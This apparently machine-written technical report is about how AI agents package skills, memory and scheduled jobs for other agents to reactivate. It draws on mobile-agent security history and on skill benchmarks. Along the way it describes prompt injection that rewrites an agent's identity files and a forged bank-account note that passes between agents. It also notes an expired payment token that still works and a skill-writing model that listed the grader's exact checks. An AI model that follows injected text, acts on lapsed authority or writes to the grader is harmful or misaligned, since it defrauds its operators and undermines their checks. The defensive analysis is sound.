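# Shared Activation Loops: Behaviour One AI Agent Packages and Another Reactivates

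## What the idea says, and what an agent's state consists of

In a shared activation loop, one AI agent packages a piece of its behaviour, along with the information that behaviour depends on, so that another agent can start it again later. The receiving agent may be a different system or the same one restarted the next morning. An AI agent here is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The program gives the model tools such as a command line or a mailbox, carries out the model's tool calls, and feeds back the results. People use such agents to write software, answer messages and watch websites for changes. Many agents work in short bursts with nothing running in between, so whatever carries over from one burst to the next must be stored outside both, in a form that a program can load.

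In a shared activation loop, one agent packages a behaviour, for instance by writing a file of instructions and notes. The package is stored or sent to another machine, and another agent later loads it and acts on it, which this report calls reactivation. The process can loop because the receiving agent may revise the notes before it stops, and the next agent then starts from the revised version. Searches of the web and research preprints found no origin for the phrase, so the definition is this report's own.

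*Behaviora* (2026) describes a conceptual architecture for robots and software agents that comes close to the idea. Agents share a representation of a behaviour, and a component called the Behavior Compiler turns it into commands for a particular robot or program. The compiler combines the shared representation with a style profile, an experience profile and the target platform, so two machines with different experience profiles may execute the same behaviour differently. This is useful when a robot with legs takes over from one with wheels, but less desirable when one accounting agent takes over from another.

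### Two meanings of "activation"

In writing about agents, "activation" often means starting one. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study, uses the word this way when it describes agents that load and edit their own configuration files during each activation. To avoid confusion, this reference calls such a period of work a run.

In neural network research, an activation is a number inside the network, and an activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces while the model processes its input. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* describes a method that pauses one model partway through a computation, merges its activation with another model's, and then lets the computation continue.

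Shared activation loops are mainly about reactivating packaged behaviour. For an agent to repeat a routine three weeks from now, the package must outlast the computation behind the routine, and activation vectors normally last only moments. *Behaviora* similarly classes network activations as "supporting mechanisms" rather than behaviour.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness, meaning the program around the model, places that request after a set of instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, it requests a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds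 the output to the end of the text, and sends everything again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user. If the user replies that the diagram lacks something, the harness adds the reply to the existing text and starts the next turn.

Codex sends the full history every time because its requests are stateless, meaning that OpenAI's server does not have to store the conversation between them. The model retains nothing between requests either. The agent's continuity comes from the growing text, which the harness assembles and the model processes anew at each step. What an agent "remembers" therefore depends on what the harness will put into that text.

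Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, and they read the source code of eleven coding agents to see what harnesses contain. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of Python, with a loop, one tool, a list of messages and a few limits. The message list grows until the run ends and holds nearly all of the agent's state. OpenCode, a much larger system, saves its message log and also uses it as a work queue. A sub-agent waiting to start is an entry in the log, and the loop takes one such entry at a time. After a crash or restart, the program can resume unfinished work from the log. This makes the log a package as this report uses the term, though nobody designed it to be passed to another agent.

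### The layers of state

In this reference, an agent's state is everything that shapes its next action and can differ between two copies of the same model. This excludes the weights, the numbers set during training, because they are identical in both copies. The table still includes them because the receiving agent may run on a different model.

| Layer | How long it lasts | Whether a person can read it |
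|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the operator changes the model | Not in any useful sense: billions of numbers |
| Activation vectors | Moments, unless a program saves them | Only with research tools, and then partly |
| KV cache | Usually minutes or hours | No |
| Text in the model's input | One run, or until the harness shortens it | Mostly; some items are encrypted |
| Memory store | Until someone deletes or overwrites the record | Usually, since most records are text |
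| Identity files | Until someone edits them | Yes |
| Skills and programs | Until someone edits or removes them | Yes, though code takes some expertise |
| Scheduled wake-ups | Until they expire or someone cancels them | Yes |
| Files and services in the environment | Independently of the agent, sometimes for good | Depends on the person's access |

Lewis found a case that shows how much of an agent's behaviour can come from outside the weights. Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. That evening, an account there accurately described an agent's memory files and how its memory resets between sessions. Within a day, several accounts were writing about the site itself. Lewis concludes from the major model providers' release notes that no new weights shipped between the opening and 5 February. If so, remarks about Moltbook must have come from text in the models' input.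 The argument relies on what the providers chose to publish. People may have prompted some of the posts, but their prompts would also have been part of that input text.

The KV cache stores vectors called keys and values, which a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, computes for each piece of text and uses when it processes the text that follows. Providers keep these vectors for a while so that the model need not process the same text twice. The keys and values at any point depend on everything before it, so the provider can reuse them only up to the point where the new input first differs from the old. Bolin lists changes that can prevent reuse in Codex, including a different model, set of tools or working directory. An early bug that listed the tools in a varying order had the same effect. With the cache, the computation needed to run the model grows in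 proportion to the length of a conversation rather than to its square. Losing the cache does not change the text the model works from, so a package meant for another agent can usually leave it out.

The text in the model's input matters far more. Before the user's request, Codex inserts a description of the folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then any standing instructions from the user, then a note of the current directory. The agent is restrained by a sandbox (an enclosure that the operating system enforces), not by the description of permissions. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to supply their own limits. Two agents can therefore load the same description of permissions and be able to do quite different things.

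Input text also has a maximum length, the context window. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step known as compaction. An early version asked the model for a readable summary. The current version gets an encrypted item from OpenAI's server that lets the model continue. The user cannot read this item, so after resuming from it they cannot directly check which details survived. Harnesses also differ in how much legible text they pass on. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex can start a sub-agent with the parent's full history or with only its last few turns.

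An agent's state also includes records that outlast a single run, which a harness loads or retrieves later. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025, keeps many of these as ordinary text files. One of them, MEMORY.md, holds a compressed history of the agent, often compressed by the agent itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, describes two ways such a memory store can mislead. Compression can remove a date or reference number that a later action needs, while the summary still looks complete. An old summary can also override fresh evidence because the search function ranks it higher.

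Identity files describe an agent's character and standing rules. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the harness loads SOUL.md (persona, tone and limits) and AGENTS.md (operating instructions) at the start of every session, and the owner can edit both in a settings page. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that ran several such agents, describes these files as a scaffold that gives a language model a lasting identity, memory and abilities. Lewis notes that the agent itself and its sub-agents can also edit the files, and that an attacker can get the agent to change them through prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. The next run loads the edited files as part of the agent's own character, no matter who changed them.

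Skills are files or folders of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied support the same file format for skills.

A scheduled wake-up starts a run without a person typing anything. Lewis describes an OpenClaw file, HEARTBEAT.md, that woke the agent at intervals, but OpenClaw has since replaced it with a system of stored jobs. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* lists four things a job can launch: a system event, an agent turn, a command or a script. The information available to the agent when it wakes depends heavily on where the run takes place. In Nous Research's agent, Hermes, a heartbeat sends a recurring instruction into an existing conversation, with all its earlier text and its cache, as *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains. A cron job, named after the standard Unix scheduler,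 opens a fresh session each time. *Automate Anything with Cron* therefore warns users to put everything the agent needs in the stored prompt, since the agent can't access the chat where the prompt was written. An instruction such as "check that thing again tomorrow" works as a heartbeat instruction but fails as a cron prompt.

The last layer is the world the agent acts on, such as a repository, a customer database or a bank. A package can point to these but cannot contain them. Ding and colleagues say an agent's records must keep track of the effects it has already had there, such as a sent message or an issued payment, even though the agent no longer controls them. Many of these effects cannot be undone. Credentials, the tokens and keys that give access to outside services, also belong near this layer, and they can keep working long after they are needed.

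### The six parts of a behavioural unit

A package that another agent can reactivate has to draw on several of these layers at once. In this report, such a package is called a behavioural unit and has six parts. This division is the report's working definition, not an established standard.

1. Trigger: the event, time or request that starts the behaviour.
2. Procedure: the steps the agent carries out, as written instructions, code or both.
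3. State: the facts, notes and unfinished business that the procedure relies on.
4. Requirements: the model, tools, files and services that must be present.
5. Authority: the set of actions that the unit may trigger or justify, and the person or rule that allows them.
6. Provenance: the record of where each part came from and what anyone has done to it since.

OpenClaw's stored jobs come close to this in ordinary software. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* says that each job keeps a schedule, a prompt, private notes called scratch, a choice of model, a session and delivery settings. The schedule is a trigger and the prompt is a procedure. Scratch is state, which the agent can read and update during a run without gaining access to other jobs' notes. The jobs also include authority and provenance, though in less detail. OpenClaw's *Managing jobs* specifies that an administrator who edits a job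 does not become its recorded creator or replace the policy under which it runs, so the right to change a job is separate from the job's own rights. But the name of a job's creator does not establish where a particular fact in its notes came from, which matters because a fact can do as much damage as an instruction.

Ding and colleagues use a finer unit, the single item of stored state. They describe each item by its authority, scope, openness to revision, provenance, recoverability and "actionability", which separates a passive fact from an executable commitment. They argue that the more directly an item can cause action, the stronger the checks on it should be. Of the 435 works they coded, only 72 dealt with authority, the fewest for any of the six properties, while 160 dealt with openness to revision. These counts reflect the survey's own coding of a selected literature, but they suggest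 that researchers have thought more about keeping stored state up to date than about what it may authorize. Ding and colleagues also respond to the objection that much agent state is disposable and that elaborate controls on it would be wasteful. They answer that the controls matter where state both persists and has consequences. A routine that approves payments meets both conditions.

### An invoice routine, three weeks later

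For example, a company's accounts office might use an agent, Agent A, to check supplier invoices. The routine Agent A packages starts whenever an invoice arrives in a certain mailbox folder. The agent compares the amount with the purchase order, and the bank account with the supplier's details on file, including any recent notes. If both match and the total is below €2,000, it approves the payment; otherwise it passes the invoice to a person. The package contains a list of invoices already approved and some notes, one of which gives a new bank account for a supplier. It requires the mailbox, the purchasing database, the payment tool and a model that reads scanned documents reliably. The finance manager gave Agent A the power to approve payments while a colleague was on leave. The package names Agent A as its author.

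Three weeks later Agent B, in the same company, reactivates it. Each of the six parts can be wrong by then.

The trigger fails if the company has since moved its suppliers to an upload portal. The mailbox folder stays empty, so the routine never starts, and from outside this looks like a month in which suppliers sent nothing.

The procedure may no longer suit the business. If the company now accepts deliveries in instalments, an invoice for half an order is correct, but the old rule still sends every such invoice to a person for review. Ding and colleagues describe the general form of this error, in which an agent distils a skill from one successful case and later replays it in a situation where it does not fit.

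The list of approved invoices in the state ends on the day Agent A wrote it. Staff have since paid other invoices by hand. If a supplier sends a reminder with a copy of one of those invoices, Agent B finds no record of payment and approves it for a second payment. Ding and colleagues report a closely related failure in agents restored to an earlier checkpoint. The restored agent words its requests slightly differently, so outside services treat them as new and repeat an irreversible action.

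Requirements can change without a visible error. When OpenClaw converted its old heartbeats into jobs, the upgrade tool removed a job's chosen model if the agent's current policy did not allow it. The tool reported the change and left the job to run on whatever model the normal rules selected. If something similar happens to the invoice routine, it will still run, but perhaps on a model that misreads a faint decimal point. The same upgrade removed a feature that suppressed duplicate messages, so a job that depended on it could start repeating itself even though its instructions had not changed.

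The authority has lapsed because the colleague is back from leave. But the access token for the payment tool still works, and nothing stops Agent B from using it.

Provenance can mislead even when every entry is true. Agent A wrote the note about the supplier's new bank account after reading an email supposedly from the supplier, but the package records only Agent A's name. To Agent B, an unverified claim from an unknown sender therefore looks like Agent A's own finding.

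Copying more of Agent A's state would not fix most of these faults, because even a perfect copy would include the outdated list and the expired permission. Agent B needs to compare the package with the present, so the package has to contain enough information about its origins and assumptions to allow that.

Any case of reactivation therefore raises two questions. The coherence question is whether the receiving agent does what the author of the behaviour intended. Repeating the same steps is not enough, as the instalment invoices show. The security question is who wrote the package, who has altered it, and what it may authorise. A good answer to one question does not settle the other. A routine with a known author, no tampering and a valid permission can still pay a supplier twice. And if the new bank account belongs to a fraudster, Agent B can check the account number on the invoice, find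 that it matches the note, and send the money, just as Agent A intended.

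## Mobile agents: programs that moved between computers with their state

Both questions came up in the 1990s, when researchers and companies built programs that could stop on one computer, cross a network with their data, and continue working on another. They called these programs mobile agents. In this section, "agent" means a program of this kind, which is ordinary code with no language model in it. A traveller might send one out to collect air fares. It would run on one airline's computer, record the price, and carry that record to the next airline's computer. Each move was a reactivation, because one computer started behaviour that another had packaged.

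### Telescript, Aglets and process migration

In the 1980s, operating systems moved programs between computers through process migration, which takes a running program off one machine and continues it on another, usually to spread the load. In *Mobile agent applications*, a set of interviews from 1999, Milojicic names four research systems that could do this (MOSIX, V Kernel, Sprite and Mach) and adds that industry adopted none of them.

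A mobile agent contains its own instructions about when and where to move. *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) defines it as a running program that moves "at times and to places of its own choosing". The agent may move between different kinds of computers with different owners, whereas process migration was mostly between similar machines.

In the early 1990s, the company General Magic created Telescript, a programming language that let programs move between computers. Jim White of General Magic probably coined the term "mobile agent" around 1994, according to *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents* (Roth, 2004). *Itinerant Agents for Mobile Computing* (Chess, Grosof and colleagues, 1995), from IBM, described programs that roam among servers until they finish their task. These programs interact with one another and with a server's resources at an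 "Agent Meeting Point". IBM's Tokyo laboratory produced Aglets, an agent system in Java, whose programs run on many kinds of computer.

Mobile agents were attractive mainly because a small program could travel to a large body of data. Dag Johansen of the University of Tromsø, one of the researchers Milojicic interviewed, had access to terabytes of satellite images. His group sent agents of 5 to 6 kilobytes to the computer that stored the images and filtered them there. The group also built the application the conventional way, with a client requesting data from a server, and found that the agents saved a great deal of bandwidth.

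### One move, step by step

Suppose the fare agent has finished at one airline, Alder, and is about to leave for another, Birch. A host here is a computer that accepts and runs agents.

1. Suspend. The agent stops running. Johansen's lesson from process migration was to let a program move when it is ready, and never to force it out in the middle of its work.
2. Serialise. Software on Alder's host turns the agent's data, such as the lowest fare so far and the airlines still to visit, into a sequence of bytes. Open files and network connections belong to the old machine, so the agent must close them or reach back to them from a distance.
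3. Send. The code and the bytes cross the network. Someone who intercepts an agent carrying an order to buy may be able to replay it and buy several times.
4. Authenticate. Birch's host checks a digital signature on the code. The signer computes a short fingerprint of the code and encrypts it with a private key; anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed and that the code has not changed since. Many systems treated the user's signature as a sign of the authority under which the agent ran.
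5. Restore. Birch's host rebuilds the data in memory and sets limits on what the agent may use.
6. Resume. The agent starts running again.

Where an agent starts running after a move depends on the kind of migration. A running program has code, data and a point of execution, which is the instruction it has reached and the stack of function calls it has yet to finish. Strong migration carries all three, while weak migration carries only code and data. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) place several systems on this scale in *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide that the US standards institute NIST withdrew in 2018 because computing had become much more complex. Sumatra, from the University of Maryland, moved the running threads of a Java program along with its code. Aglets carried the values of the agent's variables but not its position in the program or its stack. A Java applet, a small program that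 a web browser downloads, carried only code.

With strong migration, a programmer can write the fare agent as a simple loop that moves to the next airline, requests the fare and compares it with the lowest so far. The line after "move" runs on the new computer. With weak migration, the agent begins at a fixed starting routine each time it arrives, so the programmer has to make it save a note of its progress and write the routine to read that note and continue from there. A cron job in Hermes poses much the same problem, since a fresh session has only the stored prompt to work from. But coherence is easier to achieve with a conventional program, which applies the same instructions to its saved data wherever it runs, than with a language model, which may interpret the same note differently the next time.

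### Threats in each direction

Jansen and Karygiannis sort the threats by attacker and target. An agent can attack its host by using up processor time, reading data it has no right to, or posing as a more trusted agent. Agents on the same host can flood each other with messages or trick each other into giving up credit card numbers. If the host's controls are weak, one agent can rewrite another's code. Outsiders can attack the host over the network, as they can any server. Computer security tools already existed for much of this, including sandboxes and interpreters that refuse dangerous commands.

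Protecting an agent from its host is harder. The host executes all of the agent's instructions, so a dishonest operator can read or change the agent's code and data, or refuse to run it. The operator can also run an unaltered agent on an interpreter modified to give wrong results. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, notes that with the standard designs a malicious server can access an agent's complete internal state, so the agent cannot keep a cryptographic key secret. An agent that carries its owner's signing key therefore exposes that key to every host it visits. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle surveyed ways to make secure purchases with mobile agents and judged that untrusted hosts seemed to be the hardest security problem.

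Signing the code solves part of the problem. The code stays the same for the whole trip, so its author can sign it once and every later host can detect a change. The state is supposed to change at each stop, because the agent travels to collect new data. In 1999 Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no general way to detect malicious changes to the state.

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996), in *Security for Mobile Agents*, proposed a partial remedy called state appraisal. The agent's author and its owner each write a function that tests the state for signs of tampering, and they sign these functions together with the code. When the agent arrives, the host runs the functions to decide what the agent may do. The host can refuse all privileges if the state breaks a rule that should always hold, or grant only some if it fails a milder condition. This also protects the host from an agent that someone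 has corrupted along the way.

### A fare changed from 410 to 460

Alder quotes 410, and the agent records that as the lowest fare. Birch's fare is 450, which would lose, so Birch's operator changes the stored 410 to 460 and then quotes 450. The agent compares the two, records 450 as the lowest, and returns home. Its owner buys from Birch and pays 40 too much, although the agent's code is intact and worked as its author intended.

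The table compares the honest record with the altered one. The first three checks are of the kind that state appraisal can make.

| Check | Alder 410, Birch 450 | Alder 460, Birch 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Each fare lies between 100 and 2,000 | Passes | Passes |
| There is one fare for each airline visited | Passes | Passes |
| The stored lowest fare is the smaller of the two | Passes (410) | Passes (450) |
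| Alder's signature matches Alder's entry | Passes | Fails |

A narrower range of fares would not help, because Alder could easily have charged 460. An appraisal function can check whether a state is possible, but this fraud replaces one possible state with another. Jansen and Karygiannis report that the developers of state appraisal acknowledged that normal results may not always be distinguishable from deceptive ones.

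Before the agent leaves, Alder's host signs an entry containing the fare, the flight, the agent's identity and the time of the query. Birch's operator can change the fare from 410 to 460, but cannot produce a matching signature without Alder's private key. When the agent returns, the owner's computer calculates the fingerprint of the altered entry and finds that it differs from the one Alder signed. The check reveals the change but does not recover the original fare, so the owner would have to ask Alder again. The entry includes the flight and the time so that Birch cannot substitute a genuine Alder quotation of 460 from another day.

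Birch could also delete Alder's entry, leaving a record in which every signature is valid. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a scheme by Günter Karjoth and colleagues that addresses this by chaining the entries. Each host signs its result together with a link to all the earlier entries and the name of the next host. If the owner's computer begins the chain by naming Alder as the first stop, a record that goes straight to Birch has a visible gap.

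Karjoth's scheme also encrypts each result so that only the owner can read it. Without encryption, Birch could read the 410 and offer 409 without tampering with anything. But encryption also prevents the agent from comparing fares as it travels, so the comparison has to wait until it gets home.

A signature can prove who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Alder's signature proves that Alder quoted 410, but Alder may still refuse to sell at that price. In the invoice routine, Agent A's signature on the note about the supplier's new bank account would have confirmed who wrote the note, but nothing about the account.

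Jansen and Karygiannis therefore suggest limiting what a travelling agent can do. A "window shopping" agent only collects prices. A second program, which stays at home or on a trusted computer, holds the signing key and completes the purchase. A dishonest host can still mislead or destroy the travelling agent, but it gains no power to spend the owner's money.

### Computing with encrypted functions

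Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed in 1998 that a host could run a calculation without learning what it was. The owner encrypts a function *f* and sends the host a program that computes the encrypted function. The host runs this program on its own input, *x*, and returns an encrypted result, which only the owner can decrypt to get *f*(*x*).

For example, suppose the secret function is *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 5. The method needs a form of encryption, written E, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. The owner sends E(3) and E(5). A host whose input is 4 computes

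E(3)⁴ × E(5) = E(12) × E(5) = E(17),

and the owner decrypts the answer, 17. The host has done the whole calculation without seeing the 3, the 5 or the 17.

Sander and Tschudin showed how to do this for polynomials, but extending the method to arbitrary programs was much harder. Jansen and Karygiannis thought the early results promising but pointed out that a host could still refuse to run the program, replay it, or probe it by trying many inputs. The host could also enter a false *x*, and the program would then calculate correctly from a wrong number. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* adds that the method works only if the owner alone learns the result. If the host is to receive some output, the parties have to place at least minimal trust in someone else. The method alone therefore can't support a fare agent that buys on the spot whenever it finds a price below 420, because the host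 must see the decision to sell the ticket.

Another idea was to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could work out what it did or alter it unnoticed. *Protecting Co-operating Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (Endsuleit and Mie, 2002) cites a 2001 proof by Barak and colleagues that no general method can hide everything about a program except its inputs and outputs.

### Why the approach did not spread

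The researchers Milojicic interviewed disagreed about how much security was to blame. Johansen called it the main problem and said the hardest part was protecting the agent's integrity. David Kotz of Dartmouth College considered security largely solved for most purposes, as long as the application could avoid malicious hosts. These views can be reconciled. An application can avoid malicious hosts by staying within one organisation, but that excludes the open market of competing airlines, where a mobile shopping agent would have been most useful.

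A more basic difficulty was that simpler designs could do the same work. Chess, Harrison and Kershenbaum (1996) had already asked, in the subtitle of *Mobile Agents*, whether such agents were a good idea. Kotz, who was building them, told Milojicic that older technology could do almost everything they did, and that their advantage was handling many problems in a uniform way. Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents*, argued that other forms of mobile code offered similar benefits with far fewer problems. Johansen's group first designed agents for journeys with many stops, then found that in real applications most made only one. For a single stop, a client can send a program to a server and wait for the answer, without carrying accumulated state from host to host. In the fare example, the owner's computer could query Alder and Birch in turn, and Birch would never handle Alder's quotation.

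These objections apply to programs in general, and so does the burden on whoever runs the host. Kotz expected a system that accepts agents to be much harder to manage than an ordinary web server, because visiting programs behave in so many different ways. Jansen and Karygiannis warned that the security measures could slow agents down enough to cancel the benefit of moving them.

Other reasons depended on the networks of the time. Over a modem running at 28.8 kilobits per second, a 6-kilobyte agent takes under two seconds to send and a 10-megabyte image takes about 46 minutes. At 100 megabits per second the image takes less than a second, so filtering it at the source saves little time. Using an agent can even be slower on a fast network, since agents usually ran in interpreted languages. Supporters also expected agents to work for laptops and handheld devices that kept losing their connection,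 but such devices were only starting to become common around 2000.

Mobile code that moves only once did succeed. Web pages routinely send JavaScript to a browser, which runs it without forwarding it to other hosts. Kotz and colleagues concluded in 2002 that their field should turn to mobile code in all its forms. Roth traces the idea of programs that travel between machines by themselves back to the "worm" programs that John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox described in 1982, and observes that the only mobile agents in widespread use by 2004 were malware. A computer worm does not need the consent of its hosts' owners to run.

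## Skills and loops stored as files for other agents to run

An agent skill is a folder of instructions that someone publishes and a stranger's agent loads, much as a browser loads JavaScript from a web page. None of the author's unfinished work is included. Skills are the closest thing in common use to a shared activation loop, because any agent with a compatible harness can start behaviour that another agent or a person wrote down. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, compared with about 37,000 in an earlier count in January. It removed duplicates only within each source, so the number of distinct skills is smaller.

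### What a skill contains and when an agent reads it

Every skill has a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a header giving the skill's name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The skill's folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. Most skills are small. Of the 767,430 that Li and colleagues could download, 60% consisted of a single file, and the median instruction file was under 5 kilobytes.

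*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Codex and two other harnesses handle these folders. When a session starts, the harness scans certain directories and puts only the skills' names and descriptions into the model's input. If the model selects a skill as relevant to the task, the harness loads its full instructions. The agent opens scripts and reference files as it needs them. A library of fifty skills therefore initially adds only fifty names and short descriptions to the input. The drawback is that a good skill with a vague description may never be used, because the model has to choose from a line or two of text.

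The invoice routine would only partly fit this format. The description would act as a limited trigger, because it helps a running agent recognise an invoice task but can't start an agent when an invoice arrives. The instructions and scripts would hold the procedure. The list of invoices already approved would not belong in the skill, because a skill normally covers a class of tasks rather than one job in progress.

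Whether a skill can run, and what it is allowed to do, depends on the agent that receives it. A skill that tells an agent to run a Python script needs a harness with a command line and a computer with Python installed. Li and colleagues point out that a skill does nothing until a harness loads its instructions and gives the agent access to its resources. The same invoice skill could pay suppliers in one company and only draft payments in another, depending on the tools each harness supplies. Li and colleagues propose that the header should also state a skill's expected cost, the limits of its use and a simpler fallback. The header would then describe some of the skill's requirements, but not who authorized the payments.

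A skill's requirements are easier to see with robots. In *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*, Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) propose that a robot joining a team should load only the skills that suit its body. They did not test this idea; their one test concerned an inherited memory of the surroundings.

### Programs that run between model calls

Skill libraries are older than the SKILL.md format. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built a library of executable skills through practice. Executable skills avoid one source of error in written instructions, because the model doesn't have to reinterpret each step every time the behaviour runs.

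*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents write programs that keep running while the model is idle. Each agent controls a character in a shared online survival game, where it must find food, craft tools, build a shelter and fight. The agent can issue single commands or write a program that gathers resources and reacts to events until the model's next turn. The game applies the same rules to both, so a program gains no extra powers. Earlier observations can go out of date while a program runs, and the agent has to revise the program when results differ from its plan.

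Lin and colleagues report that stronger systems relied increasingly on such programs in long games, while weaker ones mostly gave commands step by step. They evaluated whole systems, including the model and the harness, so this does not show that the programs caused the better play. A more capable model may be better at writing them.

Some coding agents now write skills for their own later use. Barbaste and colleagues found the first agent-written skills in their July 2026 study of harnesses and describe Hermes as having a self-improving skill loop.

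### Loops that coordinate through records

In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that adds most of what a plain skill lacks. They work for MewDesign, which sells an AI design product, and use five agent loops to move software changes from a request to a tested release. The loops share GitHub, where the company's engineers already keep code, discussions and test results. One loop plans a change, another writes the code, a third reviews it, and a fourth releases it to a test environment. No loop may release to production, so people do that, and a fifth loop then reconciles the records.

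Each loop has six parts: a trigger, a context, an authority, a verifier, stop conditions and a rule for writing back.

1. The loop checks the trigger against the current records. The test-release loop, for example, requires a review of the latest version with no open problems.
2. It claims the work item by writing a temporary lease, which tells other loops to leave it alone.
3. It rebuilds its context from the original plan, the code and the test results.
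4. It checks the stop conditions, such as a missing test or an ambiguous approval.
5. It chooses and carries out an action within its authority.
6. It looks for evidence that the action worked, where practical from a system other than the one that accepted the request.
7. It records the evidence, or the reason for stopping, and ends the run.

Skills in this system are version-controlled operating contracts that specify which sources the agent must read, which tools it may use, what it may change and what counts as proof of success. The company revises them after mistakes. For example, a deployment service once accepted a request before the running software had changed, so the release skill now requires the agent to check which version is running and whether it is healthy.

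Pang and colleagues have the reviewing loop read the actual code changes and test results, even if the builder has already described them as correct. They do not let one loop rely on another's summary, because a summary can omit a detail the next agent needs or describe a version of the code that has since changed. If two agents use the same model and start from the same false premise, the reviewer may repeat the builder's conclusion. Private conversations are also hard for people to inspect and can vanish when a process restarts.

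Approvals follow the same principle. A person's approval works as a receipt for one action on one exact version, and a loop may use it only if all of these conditions hold:

- the approver's account is on a list of trusted accounts;
- the receipt names the right work item and environment;
- the approved version is the current one;
- the action falls within the approved scope;
- no loop has already used the receipt, and it has not expired.

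This approach would fix several faults in the invoice routine. Agent B would check the payment system instead of Agent A's old list, so it would find the invoices that staff had paid by hand. The finance manager's approval could expire when the colleague came back from leave. But the fraudulent bank account could still get through if someone had already copied it into the official supplier file, because the loop treats that file as authoritative.

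The audit of the five loops used a snapshot from 23 July 2026 with 50 records on 26 work items, all created within three days. The test-release loop locked an exact version for each of five proposed code changes. Three went on to the test environment, with evidence from the running service that the release had worked, and the other two stopped before merging.

One of the three gives the clearest account of the controls at work. The planning loop posted its plan at 05:17. A reply at 05:59 contained the approval phrase, but the system did not accept it because extra text made the format inexact. A valid approval came at 08:03, and by 14:16 the change was running in the test environment. At 14:59 a review led to a new version of the code, which invalidated the earlier approval and evidence. The reviewing loop looked at the new version at 15:56 and stopped because the passing tests still referred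 to an earlier state of the code.

Pang and colleagues say this shows the approach is feasible in one company, but not that it improves productivity or safety in general. They had no comparison group, and the system's main designer also carried out the audit. They did not deliberately interrupt the loops to test recovery or measure attempts to bypass the controls. The lease is cooperative, so two loops could read the same record at the same moment and both go ahead. Some prohibitions exist only as instructions to the model.

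The automation posts through a person's GitHub account, so readers cannot reliably tell from the author's name whether a person or a program wrote a record. If that account is also on the list of trusted approvers, checking the name cannot confirm that a person gave the approval.

### Whether skills help an agent that did not write them

SkillsBench is the largest controlled test so far. Li and colleagues gave agents 87 tasks in eight fields, from flood analysis to financial reporting, with and without skills that people had selected for each task. They ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness three times per task in each condition, and used fixed programs to mark the results. The instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to find it.

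With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. On one task, agents had to identify flood risk from river data. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions to call, they passed 68.5% of the time. But agents did worse with skills on 13 tasks. Some of these skills prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better approach that the agent would otherwise have taken.

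The harness also affected how much skills helped. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. With skills, it passed 61.2% and 53.1%. The model and the files were the same, so much of the benefit depended on how the harness presented and used the files.

The average gain probably overstates what skills do in everyday use. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and chose skills from the top quarter by their own quality score. Each agent also had only the skills that came with its task. In normal use, an agent has to pick from a library full of irrelevant skills, and choosing the wrong one may be worse than choosing none. Dong and colleagues have designed a benchmark that compares these two situations but have not yet published results.

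In SkillsBench, models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. A model was first given a task and told to write skills for it without solving it directly. A fresh session then tried the task with those skills. The pass rate fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points in all three combinations that Li and colleagues tested this way.

Bad advice explains only part of the fall. In ten of twelve runs that Li and colleagues examined, all with Codex or Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened the new skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills took effort away from the task. One generated skill contained a confident error about units, which led the agent to an answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the marking to accept the same reading of the units, so even this example is disputable. The clearest success was also misleading,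 because the model had listed the exact items that the marking program would check.

Later studies let models write skills from experience of similar tasks, and got better results. In *SkillCommit* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained an average of 26 points on four tasks from skills written by a larger Qwen model, and 21 points from skills written by GPT-5.4. *SkillCraft* (2026) had four models exchange skills on eight difficult tasks, and Claude's skills worked for all four models. Those skills had clear parameters, and the agents called them much like functions in a program, which may explain the result, though eight tasks are too few to confirm it.

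Skills written by a stronger model can help a weaker one without making it as capable as the model that wrote them. In *Work2Skill* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote skills that raised its own success rate on computer tasks from 23% to 48%. The same skills raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 6% to 14%, which is still below what GPT-5.5 scored without them.

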